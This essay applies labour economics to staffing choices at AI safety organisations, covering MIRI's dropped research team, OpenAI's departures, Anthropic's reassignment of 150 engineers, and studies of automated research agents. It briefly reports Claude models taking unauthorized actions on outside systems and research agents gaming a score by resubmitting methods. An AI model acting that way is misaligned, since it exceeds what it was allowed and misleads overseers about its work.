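Readers of the June announcement disagreed about the decision. One argued that a halt to AI development is useful mainly because it gives researchers more time, so it seemed odd to drop the researchers who might use it. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in this particular research to keep supporting it, although the employee was glad it existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team he decided that the researchers would be better off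 raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organization that had little hope for their work. A third reader thought the researchers might now attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

Two years later the researchers found a new employer. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that Demski and Garrabrant would join him and two others at Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers founded in June 2026. The following month, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had promised Resolution $160 million, the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety so far. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invited theorists to apply and offered pay well above the norm at nonprofits and universities.

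Demand for these specialists recovered, but at a different organization. If MIRI had kept the team on in 2024 to avoid replacing it later, it would have paid two more years of salaries for skills it has shown no sign of wanting again. The field as a whole probably lost well under two years of work in the meantime, because at least Demski planned to continue the same research. But nobody in June 2024 could have counted on a grant of that size, and a researcher with less savings or patience might have taken a job in another field.

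Much like MIRI's leaders, Gillen thinks efforts to delay or stop the race toward superintelligence are generally more important than technical safety work, but he still does technical work. An organization and its researchers can therefore agree about what matters most and still be right to separate if the researchers are much better at something else.

### Who would pay for the new work?

MIRI had not run out of money when it dropped the team. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. But it had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and its leaders did not know how many of its alignment research donors would also fund communications and policy. They thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because it was simpler to explain and the public had become more interested in AI. If it proved harder to fund, they would have to cut back their plans drastically.

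In December 2025 MIRI tried to raise $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. Individuals gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. About 155 earlier donors provided 62 percent of the total, and 195 new donors provided the rest. Many earlier supporters had therefore accepted the change in staffing, although the figures don't show how many had stopped giving. MIRI thought low cryptocurrency prices might also have reduced donations.

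MIRI later received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together these gifts were worth nearly four times as much as the whole fundraiser, and all the new money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift was the largest for the new strategy, and his money had also paid for much of the old one. He is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

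In December 2025 MIRI wanted to hire between two and eight communications staff within three months. It was unsure of the number partly because it didn't know how many it could afford. It looked first among people its staff already knew. Its governance team planned an eight-week fellowship for 2026, and *MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (2025) lists finding full-time staff as one of the fellowship's main goals. Recruiting through personal contacts and fellowships helps avoid bad hires, and technical employers use both methods for this reason.

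By mid-2026 MIRI was producing much more. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel on which its writers publish news and commentary about AI daily. The governance team had written six papers for a workshop at a major machine learning conference.

### OpenAI's safety researchers leave one by one

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 and gave it four years to solve the alignment problem. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

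Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April. By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future, more capable AI, and only about 16 of them remained in August. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

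The count is an estimate by one former employee, who was a critic of the company. It leaves out people who work on the safety of OpenAI's current products. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's announcement of a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers, says the company invests heavily in its own alignment research.

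OpenAI's safety staff shrank through resignations. This saved the company severance pay, but the savings don't show that OpenAI intended the researchers to leave. The researchers chose to go, so the company's hiring and dismissal costs can't explain their departures. Kokotajlo, one of those who resigned, blamed OpenAI's growing focus on products and its reluctance to let staff publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

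The shortage of computing power that Leike described resembles labor hoarding in one respect. A company can cut back on research without dismissing anyone by giving its researchers fewer chips. If Leike was right, OpenAI was paying researchers it did not fully equip, which is closer to the machine shop's idle toolmaker than anything at MIRI. Researchers kept on in this way may also leave. There is no evidence, however, that OpenAI was keeping its researchers for later work.

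### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

Anthropic reassigned staff much faster. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses. The company's newest model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using far more AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also moved some researchers from training new models to security and safeguards, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

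Anthropic's reassignment of staff was temporary. Each team had to meet strict conditions before its members could return to their earlier jobs, and most teams had done so by early summer. Anthropic disclosed the reassignment on August 31 in a post about several incidents in which its models had taken unauthorized actions on outside computer systems, so Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered it alongside the company's response to the incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the start of the reassignment to April, well before the company disclosed the incidents.

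If the 150 engineers spent an average of three months on the new work, Anthropic gave up 450 months of product engineering. It didn't have to pay severance or search for new staff. Recruiting 150 security engineers from outside might have taken longer than most of these teams took to finish their work.

The only account of how well this effort went is Anthropic's own, published when the company had reason to show that it took security seriously. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had overlooked the environments in which it and its partners test models, where the incidents occurred. That was a mistake about what to protect, so it is weak evidence of whether product engineers make good security engineers.

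### Can large companies redeploy staff more easily?

A large employer is more likely to have another suitable job for someone whose work it no longer needs. Suppose 10 percent of jobs open up each year and a particular researcher could fill one in twenty of those openings. A company with 3,000 staff would have about 15 suitable openings a year, while a nonprofit with 12 would have one about every 17 years.

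A large employer can also spare more people. Anthropic moved more engineers than Glass.ai had counted working full-time on safety there. The company could pause new features for a few months and still sell its existing products. A small nonprofit that moves four of its eight researchers stops half of its research.

Besides size, the cases differ in how similar the new work was to the old. Anthropic's engineers moved from one kind of software work to another, and programming is a general skill. MIRI would have had to turn specialists in mathematical theory into press officers or policy advisers. When the new work was similar, MIRI also redeployed people, as in 2020, when staff from the failed program moved to other experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares even made the larger change successfully, though they already had practice writing for the public.

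OpenAI had many more positions to offer than MIRI, and some of its safety researchers moved to other teams. But about half of the safety researchers left because they didn't want another job at the company.

Size therefore probably helps organizations change their staffing, but how different the new work is from the old seems to matter at least as much. None of these cases involves a large AI company trying to move many alignment researchers into lobbying or press work. If one tried and succeeded, size would look more important than these cases suggest.

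### Delay, sudden change and turnover

MIRI was slow to change, but dismissal costs explain only some of the delay. Its leaders gave up on the 2017 program in December 2020, when some staff were already leaving. For the next two years MIRI had no settled alternative, so it had no clear idea whom to hire. Such uncertainty is a reason to wait if replacing people later is expensive, even if severance is cheap.

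MIRI's Agent Foundations team left between six and eighteen months after the turn to communications, depending on when in 2023 one dates the turn. We can't tell whether adjustment costs caused that delay without knowing when MIRI's leaders first thought that the money spent on the team's salaries would do more good elsewhere. If they reached that view in early 2023, the cost of dismissing the team, or reluctance to do it, held them back for more than a year, but if they reached it in early 2024, they acted within months.

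MIRI's slow hiring is better evidence for the theory. At the end of 2024 it had a strategy and two years of reserves, but it had spent less than planned. MIRI took about two years after the first senior hires to build a communications team of seven, two of whom were its own leaders. This fits what employers say about how long it takes to find and train people in this field.

Anthropic responded quickly to a need that its existing staff could meet. This is consistent with the theory, because low adjustment costs would lead to a quick response. But a company that believes attackers may steal its most valuable product will act quickly even if the change is expensive.

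Sudden changes in staffing are harder to interpret. MIRI released a whole team on one date and built its new teams gradually, as we would expect if dismissal has a large fixed cost, such as months of meetings, and each additional hire costs more than the last. But MIRI's leaders had decided against the team's research program, so they had no reason to keep half of the team. Anthropic's move was also large and sudden, perhaps because it's easier to stop work on new features altogether than to continue with a depleted team. OpenAI lost its researchers gradually, as people made up their minds at different times.

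MIRI's total spending also does not show how much its staff changed. It was only 8 percent lower in 2025 than in 2020, or about a quarter lower after inflation, while the main work changed from alignment research to communications and governance. Spending is a poor substitute for headcount, since only about two-thirds of the 2026 budget is for people. Anthropic's totals would not show the 150 people who changed jobs within the company. Even gross adjustment would not include them, because they were neither hired nor dismissed.

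Turnover of this kind shows that headcount is the wrong measure. It isn't evidence of high adjustment costs, because an employer that could replace people at no cost would have at least as much turnover.

### Other explanations

Disagreements among MIRI's leaders may have slowed the change as much as any cost. In 2023 Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for it. A project could then continue as long as one of the three believed in it. The Agent Foundations team, which had depended on Soares and Yudkowsky, left after both had lost hope.

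A change of leadership also helps explain why MIRI turned to communications in 2023 and not in 2021. Soares thought Bourgon was better suited to the new opportunities. But those opportunities had also grown, because the public and governments had started to take the risks of AI more seriously. MIRI might have turned to communications under Soares too, and the two causes can't be separated because they arrived within months of each other.

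If Kokotajlo's account is right, staff values best explain the departures at OpenAI. People who join a company to make AI safe may leave when they stop believing the company shares that goal, however much it pays them. Values matter at MIRI too, since someone who joined to do mathematics may not want to campaign for a treaty. An employer that ignores this will overestimate how many of its researchers it can redeploy.

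Funding probably had little to do with MIRI's decision to end its Agent Foundations research, but it may have limited how fast the new teams grew. After the gifts of 2026, MIRI has three times its earlier reserves, so it should now be able to hire quickly if money was the main constraint. If it still adds only a few people a year, the harder problem is finding and training them.

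## When keeping specialists is a mistake

An employer with good reasons to change its staff slowly can still keep people it should let go. Keeping a specialist through a fall in demand makes sense only if the employer will want the skill again and the skill will still be useful by then. The decision also depends on how much time is left, because an organization that plans only two years ahead may never recover the cost of a change. The directors of an AI safety organization could misjudge future demand, how long a skill will stay useful, or how much time they have.

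### Temporary and permanent changes in demand

Manufacturers adjust employment much more to lasting changes in demand than to temporary ones. In *Firm-level shocks and labor adjustments*, Carlsson, Messina and Nordström Skans (2014) linked the output and prices of Swedish manufacturers to records of who joined and left each firm. They used the prices to help distinguish changes in demand from changes in production, then separated lasting changes in demand from temporary ones. A lasting rise in demand of one standard deviation raised employment by about 6 percent, mostly within a year, while temporary changes had little effect.

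When demand fell lastingly, the Swedish firms adjusted through more departures as well as less hiring. About half of the increase in departures came from long-serving staff, and the firms kept recruiting even while they shrank substantially. Sweden protects jobs slightly more than the average rich country, so dismissals there are not especially cheap. The published version of the study, *Firm-Level Shocks and Labour Flows* (Carlsson, Messina and Skans, 2021), likewise reports that firms responded to falls in demand through departures and to rises through hiring.

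This fits the break-even calculation, because a lasting loss eventually exceeds the cost of a dismissal. *Persistence of Shocks and the Reallocation of Labor* (Roys, 2016) estimated from French data that creating or destroying a job costs about two months' pay. A worker who produces 10 percent less than their wage would cost the firm the same amount in 20 months.

In Roys's model, the firm and its workers renegotiate pay every year, so wages absorb much of a temporary shock. A nonprofit is unlikely to cut a researcher's pay when interpretability looks less promising this year, so it bears the whole loss. Roys also calculated that removing adjustment costs would raise output by about 1 percent. The gain was 50 percent larger if all shocks were temporary, and roughly a tenth as large if all were permanent. Costs of this size therefore do little to stop firms from adapting to permanent changes,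 and they are a weak reason for an organization to keep the same staff when it knows its needs have changed permanently.

It is hard to know whether a slump is temporary. Suppose the nonprofit's directors think there is an even chance that the fall in the value of interpretability research is temporary, and that a temporary fall has a 50 percent chance of ending each year. If a year passes without a recovery, the chance that the fall is temporary drops to one in three. After two years it is one in five, and after three years one in nine. An employer who doubts that a slump will end should therefore become less willing to wait as it continues, unlike one who is unsure only about when it will end.

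The reason for the fall is often a better guide to whether to keep specialists than how long it has lasted. If a method's main assumption has failed several tests and passed none, waiting longer probably won't help. New AI systems that work differently from the ones the method was designed for would also be a bad sign.

The demand has to return to the same employer as well. MIRI's former theorists are wanted again, but not by MIRI.

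Directors should also ask how long the new work will stay valuable. If a legislature is considering an important bill this year, governance specialists are unusually valuable until it passes or fails. A nonprofit that replaces four researchers with governance specialists to work on the bill may want researchers again a year later and have to pay for a second change. The case for replacing specialists is therefore strongest when their skill has permanently lost value and the new skill will stay valuable.

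### Keep, retrain or replace?

Even a permanent change in demand doesn't settle whether to change staff, because the organization needs time to make up for what it loses by changing staff. To illustrate how much time with an invented example, suppose that a year of one researcher's technical work is worth 1 and a year of a governance specialist's work is worth 1.5.

If the nonprofit retrains the researcher, it gets 0.6 in the first year and 1.2 a year after that. The researcher never quite matches the specialist, in line with the pivot penalty. If the nonprofit replaces the researcher, it gets only 0.075 in the first year. The post is empty for six months, and the new specialist then produces 0.375 by working at half productivity for the other six, but recruiting and severance cost the equivalent of 0.3. From the second year, the specialist produces the full 1.5 a year.

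| Choice | First year | Each later year | Total over two years | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the researcher | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Retrain, governance worth 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Replace, governance worth 1.5 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 1.575 | 6.075 |
| Retrain, governance worth 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Replace, governance worth 3 | 0.45 | 3 | 3.45 | 12.45 |

When governance work is worth 1.5, keeping the researcher is best over two years and worst over five. Replacement overtakes keeping after about two years and ten months, and retraining does so after three years. By then replacement is already ahead of retraining, so retraining is never the best choice in this example. The directors might still choose retraining if they cared about the researcher's job or doubted they could find a good specialist.

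If the post stayed empty for a year instead of six months, replacement would yield 5.325 over five years, slightly less than retraining. MIRI took about two years to build a communications team of seven, so taking a year to fill a specialist post is plausible.

If governance work is worth 3, retraining or replacing the researcher is better than keeping them as they are, even over two years. Retraining is slightly better than replacement over that period because the retrained researcher starts producing valuable work sooner. Replacement overtakes retraining after two years and three months.

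The next table gives the value that governance work must exceed for each change to be worthwhile, with a year of technical work still worth 1.

| Years remaining | Retraining beats keeping above | Replacing beats keeping above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.11 |

With a ten-year planning horizon, the nonprofit should replace a researcher even if the new work would be only a little over 10% more valuable. With a one-year horizon, the new work would have to be more than five times as valuable. But directors can rarely estimate these values to within 10%, and can easily be wrong by half, so a small estimated gain isn't a good reason to dismiss someone even when the horizon is long.

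The example also counts only the nonprofit's gains. If the departing researcher fills a post at another safety group that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains more from the replacement than the table shows.

### How short timelines change the calculation

People who expect very capable AI soon often argue for changing strategy quickly, because a research program that needs ten years is of little use if only three remain, while a law might pass in time. But a short timeline also leaves less time to recover the cost of changing staff. If the horizon shrinks from five years to two, governance work has to be worth 1.84 instead of 1.25 to justify replacing a researcher.

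Both effects can come from the same news. Suppose the directors learn that they have two years instead of five, and conclude that this halves the value of interpretability research, because most of it would arrive too late. Keeping the researcher then yields 1.0 over the two years, compared with 1.8 for retraining and 1.575 for replacement. Either change is now worthwhile, though neither would have been if the value of the research had stayed the same. A shorter timeline therefore justifies a change of staff only if it greatly increases the advantage of the new work.

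When little time is left, delay can also make replacement no longer worthwhile. With three years left and governance work worth 1.5, replacing the researcher immediately yields 3.075, barely more than the 3.0 from keeping them. If the directors study the question for a year first, replacement would bring the total to only 2.575. They would then be right to keep the researcher, even if the study had confirmed that governance work was more valuable. With five years left, the same delay would reduce the total by 0.5 per researcher, but replacement would still be worthwhile.

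Nobody knows when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution around the start of 2026 that 2033 was a decent central estimate. Citing the forecasting site Metaculus, he put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 20 percent. He thought people should give extra weight to the early scenarios, because they leave less time for research and legislation and may be more dangerous.

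Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the nonprofit has two years and an 80 percent chance that it has seven. Replacing a researcher loses 0.425 in the short scenario and gains 2.075 in the long one, for an average gain of about 1.6. If the directors give extra weight to work in the short scenario, as Kidd suggests, they would have to count it almost 20 times as heavily as work in the long one before keeping the researcher was better.

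But if they think two years and four years are equally likely, the possible gain is only 0.575, and giving the two-year scenario 1.4 times as much weight is enough to reverse the decision. A small chance of very short timelines is therefore a weak argument against changing staff, but the argument becomes strong when even the longer scenario is short.

These calculations assume that work stops mattering when very capable AI arrives, which may be wrong for research. Kidd described the field's main strategy as building AI systems to speed up alignment research, and thought they might compress decades of technical work into a much shorter time. If so, modest progress on a slow problem today gives those systems a better starting point. Kidd also noted that a strong camp thinks this strategy will never work, because any AI capable enough to help would already be dangerous. Anyone who agrees with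 that camp has less reason to keep researchers on slow projects.

### Will AI systems replace the researchers?

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, the skills an employer is saving for later may be worth little by then. The best evidence for this comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

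The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. A method that closed 90, 60 and 40 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 60 percent, but a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

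The agents found methods that improved all ten behaviors. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly persisted in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods. They proposed 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

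The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas, while the researchers submitted theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts at each failure, some of which would have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. It also reported that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, agents could find promising methods, and people could refine them.

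A second experiment is more worrying for specialists who expect their judgment to stay valuable. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so guidance from experienced researchers added nothing measurable on this task.

However, people had already made many of the difficult decisions. They had chosen which failures to study, checked that the benchmarks measured them, and decided what counted as cheating. The monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

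Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to evaluate. They checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that their participants may not represent the best alignment researchers. In an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents outperformed people at working out how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. That problem is also well specified, so the result may not extend to open-ended research either.

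### Agents and open-ended research

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

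The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and searched the literature well enough to impress the reviewers. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned them after small, poorly designed tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

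The agents also received automated reviews that identified many of the faults the human experts later found. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but continued in the same direction. An experienced supervisor would probably have told a junior researcher to start again.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same failures, so the result probably doesn't depend on one company's system. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems. The agents didn't, so even specialists can underestimate how quickly part of their work becomes automatic.

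The models have since improved. *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on choosing experiments. The agents read recent papers on language technology, proposed five small experiments for each paper and ranked them before seeing any results. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

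The agents' rankings were less useful than their ideas. Their first choice matched the judges' favorite experiment more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The experiments were small and the judges were also AI models, so this is a narrow test of research taste. Kanke also cites a risk assessment in which METR, an evaluation organization, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

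*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely AI agents matched the decisions in 152 published papers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents scored 0.29 for their best idea, 0.36 for the design of experiments and 0.65 for writing up results. These scores are hard to interpret because the main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that could not have seen the papers in training, and because an idea can differ from the published one and still be good.

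*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents wrote 135 follow-up papers in the computational and physical sciences. None passed all three stages of assessment, and only 21 passed the first, which checked, among other things, whether reported numbers matched recorded results. An AI model graded the papers. A paper failed a stage if it missed a single counted requirement, so some failures may have been minor.

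The evidence is reasonably consistent if research consists of several skills. Agents are already good at running experiments and at searching for a method when there is a reliable way to score the results. They are much less reliable at deciding which question deserves an experiment, what result would answer it and when to give up. This gap could close quickly, since all of these tests date from a single year.

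### What automation does to the value of keeping someone

In interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025, organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. Some had already noticed that senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they recognized and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted it, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

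These are forecasts by people who hire researchers. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, the follow-up report's author said that MATS had not formally checked. Kirgis and colleagues' study gives the forecasts some support, because its agents failed in the way the forecasts would suggest.

Checking the agents' work may become a large part of a specialist's job. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors, even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it. People would then trust an unsafe system because of that research. This is only a partial reason to keep experts who can examine such work, because Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that human experts would miss too.

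Whether to keep a researcher can depend on whether AI raises or lowers the value of their work. In the earlier example, a researcher produced 1 every year and replacement yielded 6.075 over five years. If AI systems take over the researcher's tasks and the value of the work falls by 20 percent a year, keeping the researcher yields 3.4 over the same period. If the researcher instead uses AI systems to do more, and the value of the work rises by 20 percent a year, keeping them yields 7.4 and is the best choice. AI could also change the value of governance work, which is held constant here.

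The nonprofit should therefore decide separately about each of its eight interpretability researchers. Someone who mainly runs experiments that others have designed is doing the work that AI agents do best. The nonprofit has little reason to keep that person for a future need that an AI system may meet, though it may have other work for them. It has more reason to keep someone who can tell after two weeks that a project addresses the wrong question.

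Automation also affects how much it costs to replace a specialist. If AI tools help newcomers learn faster, employers can more safely let experienced people go, even if their skills are still valuable. But if employers stop hiring junior researchers because agents can run the experiments, fewer people will learn research taste by working beside those who have it, and today's senior researchers would become harder to replace. It is unclear which effect will be stronger, and it may depend on whether employers or funders keep paying to train people whose immediate work an agent could do more cheaply.

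### Is a small core worth keeping?

A director who accepts all this might still want to keep a few specialists in case the new strategy fails. They could keep up with new methods in the meantime, then restart the old program and train newcomers if needed. Keeping them is a sensible precaution in principle, but it has a cost.

Suppose the nonprofit keeps two researchers instead of replacing them with governance specialists. If the governance strategy works, the nonprofit loses 1.075 per researcher over five years, or 2.15 in total. If the strategy fails, the two researchers can immediately begin training three newcomers, who become independent a year sooner than if the nonprofit first had to find senior staff. That extra year from three people is worth 3. On these figures, the two researchers are worth keeping if the chance of failure is above about 42 percent. The true threshold is lower,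 because they also do useful research while the failed strategy produces little.

The value of the old research after such a failure depends on why the strategy failed and why the directors gave up the research. If they moved to governance because a legislative opportunity had appeared, and the legislature then rejected the bill, research might again be the best use of their money. If they had concluded that the research couldn't succeed in time, as MIRI's leaders did about their own, a political defeat two years later would leave even less time for it, and having kept a core of specialists wouldn't help.

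An organization may also be able to rely on specialists employed elsewhere, which would cost less than keeping its own. Kidd compared MATS to an index fund that supports many approaches because nobody knows which will work. The field as a whole can diversify in the same way even if each small organization concentrates on one approach, and a nonprofit that later needs interpretability researchers could cooperate with a group that still employs them. This works only if some groups keep their specialists. If every organization responds to the same news by dropping the same research, each expecting others to continue it, the field may lose the expertise.

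A core can also be too small. One researcher with no colleagues to criticize their ideas may slowly fall behind, and the program would end if they resigned. In an organization with twelve staff, even two people are a sixth of the workforce.

The case for keeping specialists is stronger if they have useful work to do now, such as checking automated research or helping governance colleagues find technical loopholes in a draft law. Their value then doesn't depend on the new strategy failing. If the directors can name neither such work nor a plausible event that would make them want the old program back, they are probably keeping the specialists because they don't want to dismiss their last researchers.

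## Arrangements that make staffing changes cheaper

Some arrangements lower the cost of hiring or dismissing people, while others only shift it to someone else. Labor economists have studied two in detail: temporary contracts and public subsidies for shorter working hours.

### Subsidies for shorter hours

In a short-time work scheme, a firm in a slump cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Dismissing or replacing someone costs as much as before, but the firm loses less each week on a worker it keeps. The technician from the earlier example earns $2,000 a week but does work worth only $1,200 during the slump. If the firm cuts the technician's week to three days, it pays only the $1,200 that the work is worth. Under Italy's scheme, the state would replace about 80 percent of the missing $800, up to a cap, and charge the firm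 at most 4.5 percent of the amount it replaces, or about $29 a week. The firm would then lose $29 a week instead of $800, so it would have almost no reason to dismiss the technician while the subsidy lasts, which is usually a year.

*Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) studied the Italian scheme in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Eligibility depended on having more than 15 employees and on administrative codes under rules from the 1970s, so similar firms in the same narrow industry had different access for reasons unrelated to how the recession affected them. Firms that used the scheme cut hours per employee by about 40 percent and had about 40 percent more employees than they would have had without it, so total hours fell by only about 16 percent.

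The subsidy also kept workers in firms with poor prospects. Firms in the least productive quarter before the crisis were almost four times as likely to use it as those in the most productive quarter. Three years later, workers whom the weak firms had kept were no better off than similar workers who had lost their jobs. Firms outside the scheme hired less in areas where more workers received the subsidy. Giupponi and Landais calculated that without the subsidy, Italian unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher during the recession, but productivity would have been about 2 percent higher.

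Evidence from France and Germany suggests that short-time work subsidies work best when they are narrow and short. *The heterogeneous impact of short-time work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) found that in France, each additional worker in the scheme saved 0.6 jobs in the fifth of firms with the worst fall in demand, and no detectable number in other firms. Saving a job cost 7 percent of a year's labor costs in the worst-hit firms, but 45 percent when the money paid to all other firms was included.

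In December 2012, Germany extended the maximum period for its short-time work subsidy from six months to twelve, including for some firms already using the scheme. Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, compared workers on either side of the cutoff and found no evidence that the extra six months prevented unemployment. Wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more over four years at the firms with the longer subsidy, so much of the money seems to have gone into pay.

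The hypothetical nonprofit's researchers have no idle hours to subsidize, but a funder could do something similar by paying their salaries for a year after another donor withdraws. That makes sense if the donor just had a bad year, but if the donor withdrew because the research wasn't working, the funder would be repeating Italy's mistake. To reduce that risk, the funder could ask the nonprofit to pay part of the cost, which an organization with little faith in its own program would be less willing to do. According to Bocconi University's summary of the Italian study, the economists proposed this kind of payment for firms.

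### Temporary contracts

A temporary contract lowers the cost of dismissal, because the employer can let it expire. In the technician's case this would save $4,000 in severance pay and shorten the break-even slump from 25 weeks to 20. The employer would still expect to spend $16,000 on finding and training a successor, and employers that let contracts expire have to replace people more often. Temporary contracts therefore help most where dismissal is expensive and hiring is cheap. Specialist research is closer to the opposite, particularly in the United States, where the law rarely requires severance pay.

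Short contracts also discourage training. If training costs an employer $10,000 and raises a worker's output by $500 a month, it takes 20 months to pay for itself. An employer wouldn't train someone on a one-year contract unless it expected to keep them afterward.

A 1984 reform in Spain allowed firms to use temporary contracts for permanent work, and the share of employees on such contracts rose from 15 percent to 35 percent by the mid-1990s. In most years, no more than about a tenth of temporary workers moved to a permanent contract. *Dual Labour Markets and (Lack of) On-the-Job Training* (Cabrales, Dolado and Mora, 2014) uses an international survey of adult skills to compare temporary and permanent employees. About 45 percent of the Spanish employees in the sample had received training at work in the previous year. Their column on the study, *Temporary Work is Bad for Your Cognitive Health*,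 estimates that temporary employees were 8 to 16 percentage points less likely to receive training.

The comparison controlled for education, occupation, industry and how keen people said they were to learn. Cabrales and colleagues don't claim that the contracts caused the difference, since employers may give permanent posts to the people they most want to train. The gap was smaller in Denmark and Britain, where permanent and temporary workers have more similar protection, which fits their explanation that employers train people they expect to keep.

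### Fellowships and work trials

A fellowship is also a temporary contract, but its purpose is training, and the eventual employer often doesn't pay for it. Fellowships lower the cost of hiring because somebody has already taught the candidate and watched them work. MATS now offers 12 weeks of research with a mentor, and fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The extension partly addresses the complaint that three months is too short to tell whether someone can do independent research.

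MATS reported that 61 percent of the fellows who took an extension after an early 2024 program were working full time on AI safety within five months. A third were doing independent research, so some of the 61 percent may not have had an employer. MATS had also selected these fellows twice, and many might have entered the field anyway. The figure shows that the fellowship is a common route into AI safety, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how many people the fellowship added to the field.

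Training for safety research sometimes helps people do work that its funders did not intend to support. In a survey of its alumni, MATS found three who were working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic, at least partly on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The loss is small, but the same skills will remain useful for both safety and capabilities work.

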